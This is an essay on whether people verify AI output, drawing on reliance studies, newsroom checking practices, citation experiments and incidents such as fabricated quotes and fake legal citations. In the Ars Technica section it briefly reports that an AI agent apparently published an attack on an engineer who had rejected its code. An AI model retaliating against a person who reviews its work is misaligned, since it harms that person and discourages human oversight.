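Ryser and colleagues found that some participants said they always verified AI output but also admitted to accepting its summaries uncritically. Perhaps they didn't think of a summary as containing claims to verify. An employee who would look up any surprising statistic might never compare a summary of a contract with the original, although an omitted clause could do as much damage as a wrong number.

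The survey probably overstates how carefully most people check. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 82% already knew that AI systems make things up. The questionnaire also included an example of a made-up answer, which alarmed some participants and may have led others to describe themselves as more careful than they were.

Confidence also seems to matter. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers about tasks they had done with generative AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Either kind of confidence could affect how much people check, however fast the AI produces its output.

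People's impressions of their work can also differ from the records. In the Stanford pilot, clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, but the time recorded in the logs did not change. The clinicians weren't necessarily wrong, since the drafts may have made the work easier without making it faster. But feeling that AI saves time doesn't prove that people have more time for checking.

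Even a detailed question about corrections may not show how much people check. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors that included 141 users of AI note-taking tools, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, while 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. The second group may have checked carelessly, or their notes may have needed fewer corrections.

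### Separating speed from trust, skill and workload

At the software company, several other things changed along with the speed of writing code. Reviewers had more to read, AI tools took over part of the reviewing, and the company's target rewarded merged changes. New AI models also came out, and many people considered them much better at programming. If these models wrote code with fewer errors, each change needed less checking.

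He et al. could compare each developer's output before and after they started using AI. For the decline in human review, they had only one company's trend, with no similar group of reviewers working without AI for comparison. They describe the decline but don't estimate how much of it AI caused.

Differences in skill are another problem when comparing heavy and light users, because people choose how much AI to use. The developers who adopted it first were already producing far more pull requests than their colleagues. In a survey, experienced people might check less because they recognise good work quickly, or more because they know what can go wrong. The comparison would mix these differences in skill with any effect of speed.

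The San Diego study avoids much of this through random assignment, but it varied only whether doctors had a draft, and nearly all the drafts came quickly. It therefore can't show whether doctors would have read the same draft more carefully if it had taken an hour to arrive.

Workload is the hardest factor to separate from speed, because faster writing can increase it. If a developer uses AI to write twice as many changes and her reviewer then comments on a smaller share of them, the AI's speed has contributed to that drop, but only by increasing the number of changes.

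A company could test this by capping some randomly chosen reviewers at their old number of pull requests while the rest took whatever came in. If the capped reviewers resumed commenting at their old rate, workload would be the likely cause of the decline. To test speed alone, the company could release half the AI-written changes to reviewers immediately and hold the other half for a few hours, keeping each reviewer's workload the same. It would need to plant errors in some of the changes in every group, because the number of comments doesn't measure how many mistakes reviewers caught.

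## How human publishing makes time for checking

At newspapers and magazines, other people handle a reporter's draft before it is published, often over several hours. Some of that time is set aside for checking. The rest goes to phoning people, writing and printing, and reporters also find mistakes while this work is going on. AI produces a draft without those hours, so it matters how much of a publisher's checking used to happen during them.

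### One article from commission to correction

Suppose a local newspaper reports on the bus contract from the earlier example. An editor commissions the article and asks the reporter what is new about it and who could confirm it. He mainly wants to choose a story worth printing, but the questions also help exclude rumours and stories the paper ran last month.

The reporter reads the contract and the passenger figures, which show a fall of 2%. She had planned to write that people were giving up on buses. She phones a depot manager, who confirms the figure, then mentions that roadworks closed the busiest route for three months and that most other routes gained passengers. She called to check the figure and learned about the roadworks only because she was talking to someone who knew the network. No later check was designed to find this, and an editor who compared the draft with the spreadsheet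 would see 2% in both.

Writing exposes other gaps. When the writer tries to explain what happens when the contract ends, she realises she doesn't know whether it renews automatically, so she goes back to look. Nobody at the paper thinks of writing as a check, and it isn't a reliable one, because she could have hidden the gap with a vague sentence.

The editor then reads the draft for weak points, which is an intended check. He asks how she knows that the company threatened to pull out, and whether it has had a chance to respond. She can answer at once, because she remembers which councillor told her and how sure he sounded.

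At some publications, the article next goes to a fact-checker, who compares names, figures and quotations with the reporter's documents, notes and recordings, and may phone her sources again. *Fact-Checking* (2010), a collection of texts for a conference from the German journalism association netzwerk recherche, describes checking as part of every journalist's job but adds that some newsrooms employ separate staff for it. The association's handbook *nr-Werkstatt Nr. 16* has chapters on fact-checking at The New Yorker and at the German magazines Der Spiegel, stern and GEO. A local paper is unlikely to have such staff, so the reporter may be the last person to compare the article with its sources.

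A copy editor corrects spelling, grammar and style, and also notices that the depot manager's name has two spellings and that three percentages add up to 104. If the article accuses a councillor of taking gifts from the bus company, a lawyer reads it too. He asks what the paper could prove in court, so he may cut a true claim that it couldn't prove, and he has no particular reason to ask about roadworks.

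The finished article may then wait a few hours for the printing press. A production editor uses part of that time to check that the headline doesn't claim more than the article does. The reporter may also have second thoughts about a sentence over dinner and phone the desk to change it. This extra time for checking is a side effect of printing, and a website might publish the article with no wait at all.

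After publication, the newspaper relies on readers and the people named in the article to report mistakes its staff missed. An editor checks each complaint and prints a correction if it is right. This check is also intended, but it works only if someone notices the mistake and reports it, and by then other people have read the article.

The table compares this article with two AI drafts, one that the paper publishes directly and one that it sends through the same desk.

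| Stage | Reported article | AI draft published directly | AI draft sent through the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Editor asks what is new and who can confirm it | Someone writes a prompt | Remains if an editor sets the task |
| Reporting | Reporter learns things she didn't ask about | Disappears | Disappears unless someone makes the calls |
| Drafting | Reporter notices what she can't explain | Disappears | Disappears |
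| Editing | Editor asks the reporter how she knows | Disappears | Remains, but no author can answer from memory |
| Fact-checking | Checker uses the reporter's notes and recordings | Disappears | Remains, but the checker has to find the sources |
| Copy-editing | Copy editor finds slips and contradictions | Disappears | Remains |
| Legal reading | Lawyer asks for the reporter's evidence | Disappears | Remains, but there may be no evidence |
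| Wait before publication | Staff have time for second thoughts | Disappears | Remains if the paper keeps its schedule |
| Correction | Reporter goes back to her notes | Remains | Remains, but the cause is harder to trace |

If the newspaper publishes the AI draft directly, readers do nearly all the checking. The AI's speed makes this possible, but someone at the paper still has to decide to skip the editor, the copy editor and the lawyer.

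Sending an AI-generated draft through the desk keeps those people but makes their work harder. The person who wrote the prompt can hand over the files she gave the AI, but she may not know which one, if any, a sentence came from. A reporter can warn the desk about a sentence she isn't sure of, but a generated draft tends to read equally smoothly throughout, so the desk has fewer hints about where to look.

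The desk can make up for this by tracing every claim and making the phone calls itself. Suppose the reporter would have spent 16 hours on the article and the desk three. If the AI writes a draft in a minute and the desk needs nine hours to check it from scratch, the paper still saves ten hours. But an editor may keep allowing only three hours for desk work, because the people and the steps look the same as before.

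The reporter could also do the reporting herself and have the AI write from her notes. She would still talk to the depot manager and could still tell the editor where each claim came from. If the AI didn't change anything in her notes, she would lose only what she might have noticed while writing.

### How much checking newsrooms did before chatbots

Many newsrooms did much less checking than this even before chatbots. In the 2008 German study *Journalistische Recherche im Internet*, by Machill, Beiler and Zenker, observers followed 235 journalists for a working day each and logged what they did. Only 7.9% of the research steps were for checking sources and facts. Nearly all the others were for finding topics or gathering more material.

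This is a share of steps, not of working time. The observed days averaged just over eight hours, and the journalists spent a little under half of that time on research. If a check took as long as any other step, the average journalist spent roughly 20 minutes a day checking. The true figure may be higher, because they did much of their checking by phone or by asking colleagues, which probably takes longer than a quick search.

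Of the 235 journalists in Machill and colleagues' study, 202 checked at least one fact on the day they were observed, but only 53 did anything to check a source. The journalists knew that someone was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. The researchers' conclusion that checking hardly happens any more goes too far, because most of the journalists checked a fact and there was no earlier figure for comparison.

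Newspapers also print many stories that their own reporters did little to research. In *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues traced the origins of 2,207 domestic news stories that five British national newspapers printed during two weeks in 2006. They searched for press releases and news agency reports on the same subjects and compared the texts. They found that 60% of the stories came wholly or mainly from such material or from other media, and only 12% were entirely independent of it.

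Bylines often hid newspapers' reliance on agency copy. The Daily Telegraph ran a front-page story about broken sewer pipes at Wembley Stadium under a reporter's name, although most of its key facts and quotations had appeared the day before in copy from the Press Association, a British news agency. The agency has its own reporters, so a newspaper that reuses its work may be relying on their checking. But agency reporters told the researchers that they wrote up to ten stories a day. Among the 259 stories in the sample that seemed to come entirely from public relations material, 47% closely matched agency copy. A reader who sees the same claim in three newspapers may think three newsrooms confirmed it when all three copied an agency that had copied a press release.

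*More than half Australian newspaper content is PR-led, says six-month study* describes a similar pattern. Public relations prompted nearly 55% of about 2,200 newspaper stories over five days, with shares ranging from 42% at one paper to 70% at another. This measure is looser than the British one because a reporter who starts from a press release can still investigate it.

Press releases resemble AI drafts in that they arrive finished and fluent, and an editor can print one with almost no work. Unlike an AI draft, though, a press release usually comes from someone a reporter can phone to ask where a figure came from.

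Lewis and colleagues also looked for signs of checking in the printed stories. Of the 112 stories based on specific factual claims, 70% contained no corroboration of the claim and only 12% corroborated it thoroughly. These figures probably understate how much checking went on, because a reporter who confirmed a claim by phoning an expert but didn't mention the call would count as not having checked.

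A news story can quote its sources clearly even if nobody has tested what they said. For example, a fact-checker can confirm that a councillor described the buses as empty without finding out whether they were. *Making Sources Visible*, an analysis of news texts from 2007, 2013 and 2019, found that the texts rarely presented firsthand evidence and mostly relied on what people had said.

### Whether speed was to blame

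Lewis and colleagues estimate that the average number of editorial pages in British national newspapers rose from 14.6 in 1985 to 41 in 2006, while the number of journalists stayed about the same. Journalists therefore had more to write, although computers had made some of the work quicker. Most of the journalists the researchers contacted thought that checking had declined. This is plausible, but the researchers analysed stories only from 2006, so they could not test whether reporters had checked more in 1985.

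Reich and Godler tested the link between time and checking more directly in *A Time of Uncertainty* (2014). They asked reporters at 11 Israeli news organisations how they had put together each of 1,023 selected news items and how long it had taken. The table gives some of the results.

| Time spent on the item | Average number of sources | Cross-checking | Public relations involved |
|---|---|---|---|
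| 15 minutes | 2.4 | 11% | 53% |
| 1 hour | 2.7 | 18% | 42% |
| 3 hours | 3.1 | 20% | 30% |
| 6 hours | 3.4 | 15% | 31% |
| 12 hours | 6.2 | 12% | 28% |
| 24 hours | 4.0 | 6% | 29% |

Reporters with less time used fewer sources and cross-checked less. But the correlation between time and cross-checking was weak (0.13, where 1 is perfect) and not statistically significant among television reporters. Cross-checking was most common on items that took one to three hours, and reporters who spent 24 hours on an item cross-checked less than those who spent 15 minutes. Cross-checking seems to increase with time only up to a point, and reporters may spend any further time on other things.

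The type of story could also explain part of the pattern. A reporter may need only 15 minutes to report a road closure and see no reason to cross-check it, however much time she has. Press releases probably make reporters faster, too. Reich and Godler call public relations a "time subsidy" that saves reporters work. Its high share in the quickest items therefore doesn't prove that reporters turned to it because they were hurried.

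The study also recorded the time between a reporter filing each article and its publication, which is close to the release interval. This time was much shorter for online articles than for print articles.

| | Print | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter finished within an hour | 30% | 72% |
| Published within an hour of filing | 0% | 68% |
| Published within six hours of filing | 4% | 90% |

Editors of online articles therefore had less time to find mistakes before publication. That doesn't prove they checked less, because a printed article can spend most of its wait unread in a queue. The German study adds a little evidence. When online journalists checked something, they used the phone less than journalists in other media and were more likely to ask a colleague in the newsroom. A colleague may know the answer, but may also lack first-hand knowledge of the subject, such as whether there are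 roadworks on a particular route.

Staffing is difficult to separate from speed. In the survey that accompanied the German observations, 79% of 601 journalists agreed at least partly that the internet had increased the pressure to be up to date. Fachjournalist's *Journalistische Recherche im Internet* (2009), a trade journal's article about the study, suggests that the lack of checking may have come from a combination of this pressure, the flood of information online and smaller newsrooms. It also reports that Machill and colleagues recommended new teams to take over the checking, modelled on American and British fact-checkers. Such teams would add staff but would also need time to work before publication.

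None of these studies counted mistakes, and neither copying from a press release nor spending two days on a story determines whether it is accurate. To measure how often published stories contain errors, researchers would have to recheck the facts or ask the people named in the stories. Those people know whether a newspaper has their age and job right, but they may call a fair description wrong because they dislike it. The studies do show that stories often got little checking before generative AI, and the Israeli results suggest that haste was part of the reason.

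### An earthquake 92 years late

In June 2017, researchers at the California Institute of Technology corrected the recorded location of the 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake. According to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017), a seismologist had pointed out that some of the old locations were wrong. On June 21, software at the US Geological Survey (USGS) treated the correction as a new magnitude 6.8 earthquake and emailed subscribers an alert.

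The Los Angeles Times used a program called Quakebot to turn these alerts into short articles. Quakebot followed fixed rules and lacked a chatbot's flexibility, and the newspaper sent out its story about the earthquake automatically. TheWrap's *Fake California Earthquake Alert Sends Twitter Into a Tizzy* (2017) gives the time of the alert as about 4:51 p.m., while LAist gives the time of the newspaper's report as about 4:30.

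Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday by mistake* (2017) says the USGS announced on Twitter shortly after the alert that it was a false alarm, published a fuller statement within half an hour and emailed a correction after about an hour. The Los Angeles Times deleted its tweet and explained that an algorithm had written the story and that the USGS alert was incorrect.

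That was true, but the newspaper could have caught the mistake. The alert gave the date of the earthquake as June 29, 2025, eight years in the future. *California earthquake alarm sounded* (2017) reports that few other news organisations reacted directly to the alert because of that date. CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* adds that such alerts carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them. People in Los Angeles could also tell that the ground hadn't moved. The broadcaster KABC published Sheppard's (2017) report, *A 6.8 quake in Santa Barbara*, under a headline that asked readers whether they had felt it and added, "Neither did we".

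The newspaper needed a context check before publication. Comparing the article with its source would not have revealed the mistake, because the magnitude Quakebot reported was in the alert. A person might have noticed the future date in a few seconds, but the program could have rejected it instantly, so the newspaper could have prevented the mistake without slowing publication.

Speed also mattered here because people near a real earthquake want to know about it quickly. Gizmodo Australia (2017) reports that the paper had used Quakebot since 2014 to cover hundreds of earthquakes. Holding each report for ten minutes so an editor could check it would have delayed hundreds of stories to avoid one false one. A sensible compromise might be to publish reports of small earthquakes immediately and have a person check reports of large ones first. Claims Journal's *Report of Major California Quake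 a False Alarm* (2017) reports that false alarms from the USGS service were fairly common but seldom involved such a large earthquake or such a populated area.

### A summer reading list with invented books

On May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times included a section on summer activities called "Heat Index." Its reading list credited real authors with books they had never written. One was *Tidewater*, attributed to the novelist Isabel Allende. Tribune Chronicle's *Fictional fiction* (2025) reports that more than half of the books were fake and that The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried the section.

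By May 20, readers were posting photographs of the list. The Sun-Times responded that the section was "not created by, or approved by, the Sun-Times newsroom" (statement reproduced by Comic Sands, 2025). The newspaper had licensed the section from King Features, which supplies ready-made content to newspapers. The writer, Marco Buscaglia, said he had used AI and hadn't checked the results. He told 404 Media, "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious" (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, 2025).

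King Features fired him. The Rapid City Post's *Fictional fiction* reports that the newspapers said they were removing the section from their digital editions, but they could not take back the printed copies.

At least two checks were missing. Buscaglia didn't look the books up, and nobody at Chicago Public Media, the newspaper's owner, read the section before it went out. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a company spokesman who said the company had historically not reviewed the inserts it bought from King Features. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem* quotes a statement by chief executive Melissa Bell, who called the inaccuracies unacceptable and said it was equally unacceptable that the paper had not told readers the section came from outside the newsroom.

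Buscaglia took full responsibility. In an email to the broadcaster NPR, quoted in WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025), he wrote that the Sun-Times trusts the content it buys to be accurate and that he had betrayed that trust. The newspaper's policy of not reviewing the inserts depended on his research method as well as his honesty. Someone who compiles a reading list by hand usually starts from books she has read, seen in a shop or found in a publisher's catalogue, so she is unlikely to recommend one that doesn't exist. That safeguard needed no planning, but Buscaglia removed it when he used AI for the research, and the newspaper's policy did not change.

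Nobody had the job of reading the supplement's pages, which explains the newspaper's part in this better than haste does. A summer supplement is not breaking news, and someone could have looked up the titles in a library catalogue in a few minutes. With another week before printing, the same books would probably still have appeared.

### Words a source never said

On the afternoon of Friday, February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer. An AI agent had apparently published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The article included quotations attributed to Shambaugh, who pointed out that he had never said those words.

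Ars Technica took the article down on February 15. In a note quoted by 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher said it had contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called this a serious failure of the site's standards. He added, "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said." According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, Fisher also cited a policy requiring clear labels on AI-generated material.

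Benj Edwards, one of the article's two named reporters, explained later that day how the mistake had happened, and Harrison Dupré quotes his account at length in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Edwards said he had been working in bed with a fever and very little sleep. He tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from his source material, and when it failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him find out why. During that exchange, he got a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words and mistook it for an exact quotation. He said that he and his colleague had written the article themselves and that his colleague had no part in the mistake.

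On February 27, the site's creative director told readers that the site had completed its review and would publish a guide to how it used AI. By the next day, Edwards' biography on the site described him in the past tense, and Harrison Dupré reports that the site had fired him.

The failure occurred when quotations were taken from the source material into the draft. A reporter who copies a quotation by hand has to look at the original words, so she compares her copy with them without thinking of it as a check. Edwards gave that step to an AI tool, and nobody deliberately compared the quotations with the source before publication. A human-written article can therefore lose the same incidental checks as a generated one if AI handles part of the reporting.

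The correction depended on Shambaugh, the one reader who could spot the mistake without any research because he knew what he had said. Other readers would have had to find the original, and few people look up a quotation that sounds right. Invented quotations from someone who never sees the article could easily stay online for years. Fabricated citations in court filings and research papers are easier to expose, because anyone can check whether the cited work exists.

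### Separating haste from a missing reader

Three cases can't show how often checking succeeds, or whether AI has made failure more common, because errors that editors catch or nobody notices rarely become news. Quakebot's hundreds of earlier reports give some idea of scale, but nobody checked them all for mistakes.

Publishers' statements are better evidence of what happened than of why it happened. The Los Angeles Times pointed to the faulty alert, the Sun-Times to an outside supplier, and Ars Technica to what Fisher called an isolated incident. Each explanation fits the facts, but each makes the publisher's own routine seem less important. Firing the writer shows whom the employer blames, but not whether an editor with another half hour would have caught the mistake.

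A publisher can also lack time or staff for checking without lacking both. A longer wait would not have helped the Sun-Times unless someone had used it to read the supplement. At Ars Technica, another editor might have compared the quotations with the source in ten minutes, or might have trusted an experienced reporter to have done so already. Edwards blamed his illness and said he should have taken a sick day. If he had, the site would have had to find a colleague to finish the article or publish it later.

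## Whether requiring citations gets outputs checked

An employer who can't give staff more time or a second reader could still require a citation for every claim in an AI draft. The rule takes almost no effort to follow, because the AI writes the citations along with the text, but it is less clear whether the rule leads anyone to check the draft.

Suppose the sentence about a 12% fall in bus passengers now ends with a footnote to the passenger spreadsheet. The employee will catch the error only if the footnote leads to a real spreadsheet, she opens it, and she sees that it doesn't support the sentence.

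| Step | What can go wrong | Does a citation rule prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The AI invents a report | No, because an invented report also fills the footnote |
| The reader can see what the source is | The claim has no footnote | Yes |
| The reader opens it | She assumes the footnote is right | No |
| The source supports the claim | The spreadsheet shows a fall of 2% | No |

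When people wrote briefings themselves, a footnote usually meant the writer had looked at the source, but an AI can add one without anyone opening the source. Footnotes also can't help readers notice omissions, such as a missing renewal date.

### Real sources and random ones

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what people do when an AI's sources are real, relevant and mostly accurate. They gave 308 American adults hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from a made-up AI, which was wrong half the time. The answers had an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

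| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted it when wrong | Accepted it when right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Sources without an explanation made people accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. But chatbots nearly always explain their answers, and explanations made people more likely to accept wrong ones. When a wrong answer came with both an explanation and sources, people accepted it about as often as when it came with neither.

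When a question had sources, participants clicked on one about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on any. Those who clicked spent about a minute longer on the question. When Theta was wrong, they answered 37.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Those who clicked still got most of these questions wrong, perhaps because they opened a source that didn't settle the question or skimmed past the part that did.

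In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT clicked on sources far more often (63.8%). A company that tests its citations by watching people use them could easily overestimate how much its customers check.

Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. This gap was larger than the one that sources produced, and readers could notice a contradiction without leaving the page. However, only three questions had contradictions, and the researchers didn't assign them at random.

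Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also tested irrelevant citations. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate how much they trusted every answer. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw links to pages that matched the answer, while others saw links the researchers drew at random from other people's questions.

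Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, although random links raised trust less than matching ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over its number. This takes about a second and would often have exposed a link to an unrelated subject, but participants did it for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. The researchers counted hovering as checking, although it doesn't show that anyone read the page. Participants had less trust in the answers they checked. They may have lost trust because of what they saw, or checked because they already had doubts.

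The chatbot wrote each answer before a search engine looked for pages that resembled it, so even the matching links weren't the sources of the answers. The search also delayed cited answers slightly, which may have added a little to people's trust in them, since Tan and colleagues found that people considered slower answers more thoughtful. The delay can't explain the gap between random and matching links, because the search ran for both.

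### Searching for the answer or receiving it

With an ordinary search engine, people often have to open a source to get the answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared this with an AI search tool that answered directly and showed no sources. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business by comparing the ratio of cargo space to length. The researchers chose the last pair because the AI tended to give wrong information about one of the cars.

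| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, last pair | 93% | 47% |

AI search halved the time people took, and they were no less accurate on the first four pairs of vehicles. On the last pair, the AI tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up when the task called for seats down. A citation might not have exposed this error, because a reader who checked the manufacturer's website could have found the same number and missed the label saying it was for seats up.

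Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked a single question about the last pair, and 23 of them got a wrong answer and used it. All 11 people who asked four or more questions chose correctly, but they happened to get accurate answers and hadn't caught a mistake. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked about the same car or measurement again. People rated the two tools as equally reliable.

Whether the saved time was worth it depends on how often the AI errs and how serious a mistake is. If one choice in twenty were as difficult for the AI as the last pair, then over a thousand choices AI search would save 30 hours and cause about 23 extra mistakes. That is worthwhile only if avoiding a mistake is worth less than about 80 minutes of the user's time, which is unlikely when someone is buying a delivery vehicle.

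The experiment can't separate speed from the other differences between the tools. A slow AI tool with no sources might have misled people just as often.

In a second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool. Some versions coloured numbers by the model's confidence, measured as the probability the model gave each number when writing it. On the hard pair, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with low-confidence numbers in red, and 58% with high-confidence numbers in green as well. The red numbers led more people to ask a follow-up question.

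Asking again helped partly because the researchers had given the AI correct measurements for every question except the first one about the hard pair. An ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake. The result is good evidence that a warning on a particular number gets people to recheck it, but weaker evidence that rechecking with the same AI would help. Such warnings also miss errors the AI makes with high confidence.

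### How often people open the links

AI services vary widely in how often they cite any source. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected answers to 651 queries between June and September 2026. The share of answers with no citations was 15.6% for Gemini, 30.8% for ChatGPT and 95.8% for Perplexity. The Perplexity figure is surprising because the Perplexity answers Kim and colleagues collected in 2024 had five to ten sources each. The questions or settings may explain the difference.

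People rarely follow the links they are given. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing when there was a summary (26% against 16%).

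People ask different questions when they get a summary, which could explain some of the gaps. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the gaps remained after adjusting for the length and wording of each search and for differences between people. The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each summary and only the next page a person visited.

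Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested directly whether Google's AI summaries reduce clicks on ordinary results. More than a thousand Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks, and it removed the summaries for a randomly chosen group. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people averaged 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when the extension hid it and 0.38 when it didn't, so the summaries reduced clicks by 38%. A later account of the experiment, the Indian School of Business's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, gives the reduction as 39.8%. Removing the summaries did not change how satisfied people were with their searches.

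A ready-made answer reduces visits to sources, though most of the lost visits were probably not made to check anything. Without a summary, people opened a page to find the answer, and while there they could see who had written the page and what else it said. As in newspaper reporting, some checking used to happen while people were doing something else.

People go from ChatGPT to other websites even less often. Using records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that people visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google searches. Over the ten months, about three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it. The ChatGPT and Google percentages aren't directly comparable, because many ChatGPT sessions, such as those asking for a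 politer version of an email, involve no web search and so offer no source to open.

Other figures look much higher. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, discusses a British survey by Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior*, people opened a second source to verify what they were reading in 38% of sessions with a Google AI summary, and they scrolled further when the subject was health or money.

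The survey measures how many people ever click, so it is compatible with very few clicks per answer. The 38% covers any second source, including Reddit and YouTube, while Pew's 1% covers only the links inside the summary. Some people evidently check elsewhere, which can be better because a source the AI didn't choose is less likely to share its mistake. But the gap is so large that differences in who took part, or in how the researchers observed them, probably matter too.

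AI companies have a reason to add links whether or not anyone opens them. *Search Arena* (2025) asked users which of two AI search answers they preferred, and found that they favoured answers with more citations. A link can also be real, visible and accurate but still be poor evidence. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, 64% of ChatGPT's citations led to brands' own websites. If the bus briefing cites the bus company's website for the claim that its buses run on time, opening the link will only confirm that the company says so.

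### Citations that courts could not find

Court filings are a useful test of a citation rule because lawyers had to cite their authorities long before chatbots existed. The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, and the opposing lawyer has a stronger motive to look up every case than most readers of office documents have to check their sources.

The best-known judgment is Mata v. Avianca, which a federal court in New York issued in June 2023. A passenger's lawyers had cited several decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the airline's lawyers couldn't find them. When the court asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. The lawyer who signed the filing hadn't looked the cases up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000,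 and wrote that lawyers may use AI but remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, usually fake citations. The list had 129 cases around May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) and 1,545 in early June 2026 (TinyApps, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). By October 10, 2026, it had 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. It had grown by about five cases a day since June.

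These cases show that a citation rule, a signature and the threat of a fine don't reliably get citations checked. Because the list contains only reported failures, it can't be used to estimate how often the rule fails. The number of cases may have grown because more people use AI, because people check less carefully, or because opponents and judges now know what to look for. The list also includes people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose.

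The list probably understates how often filings misstate real cases, because someone has to read the case to notice the error. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering invent less but still make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

The library describes a 2026 change to one US state's court rules that requires filings to include a verification that the legal authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". The signing lawyer was already responsible for this, so the main benefit may be the reminder. But she can still sign the verification without opening any of those authorities.

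Research papers have the same problem, but usually no opponent is looking for it. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI writing, reported finding about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 of the more than 4,800 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those 50 papers were about 1% of the total, and all had passed peer review. The organisers replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. This is fair, but a researcher who didn't check a reference may not have closely checked other things the AI wrote.

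### When a footnote takes the place of a check

Citations could lead readers to check less if they treat them as proof that someone has already checked. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study said that the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 and cut the share who would have asked a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because the sources helped people get more of these questions right, but people still got more than two thirds wrong.

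People accepted fewer wrong answers with sources than without, so the results don't show that citations reduce checking overall. However, the researchers warn that bad sources might lead people to accept more wrong answers, by making those answers look trustworthy without giving readers anything that would correct them.

The risk is probably greater when several people handle a document. The employee may leave the footnotes for her manager to check, while he assumes she opened them before sending him the briefing. If the draft had no footnotes, he might have asked where the 12% came from.

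### Getting someone to look at the source

If a designer puts the evidence next to the claim, readers can check it without opening anything. If the briefing showed the two passenger totals from the spreadsheet beside the sentence about a 12% fall, the employee could see the contradiction while reading. The maze experiments support this, since people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's route was easy to check. The contradictory explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment also support it. None of these experiments tested quoted passages in a long document, where readers might learn to skip them.

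The software would have to copy the passage straight from the file, because an AI that writes out the passage can invent that too, as the lawyers in Mata found. A copied passage can still mislead if it stops too early, for example just before a contract's list of exceptions.

Software can quickly and cheaply check whether a source exists by searching for it in a catalogue. Charlotin offers a reference checker called Pelaikan, which TinyApps describes as a way to catch invented material before it reaches a court. A check like this could have caught the fake cases in Mata and the invented books in the Chicago Sun-Times. It will also flag some real sources that its catalogue doesn't include, so a person still has to review the sources it flags.

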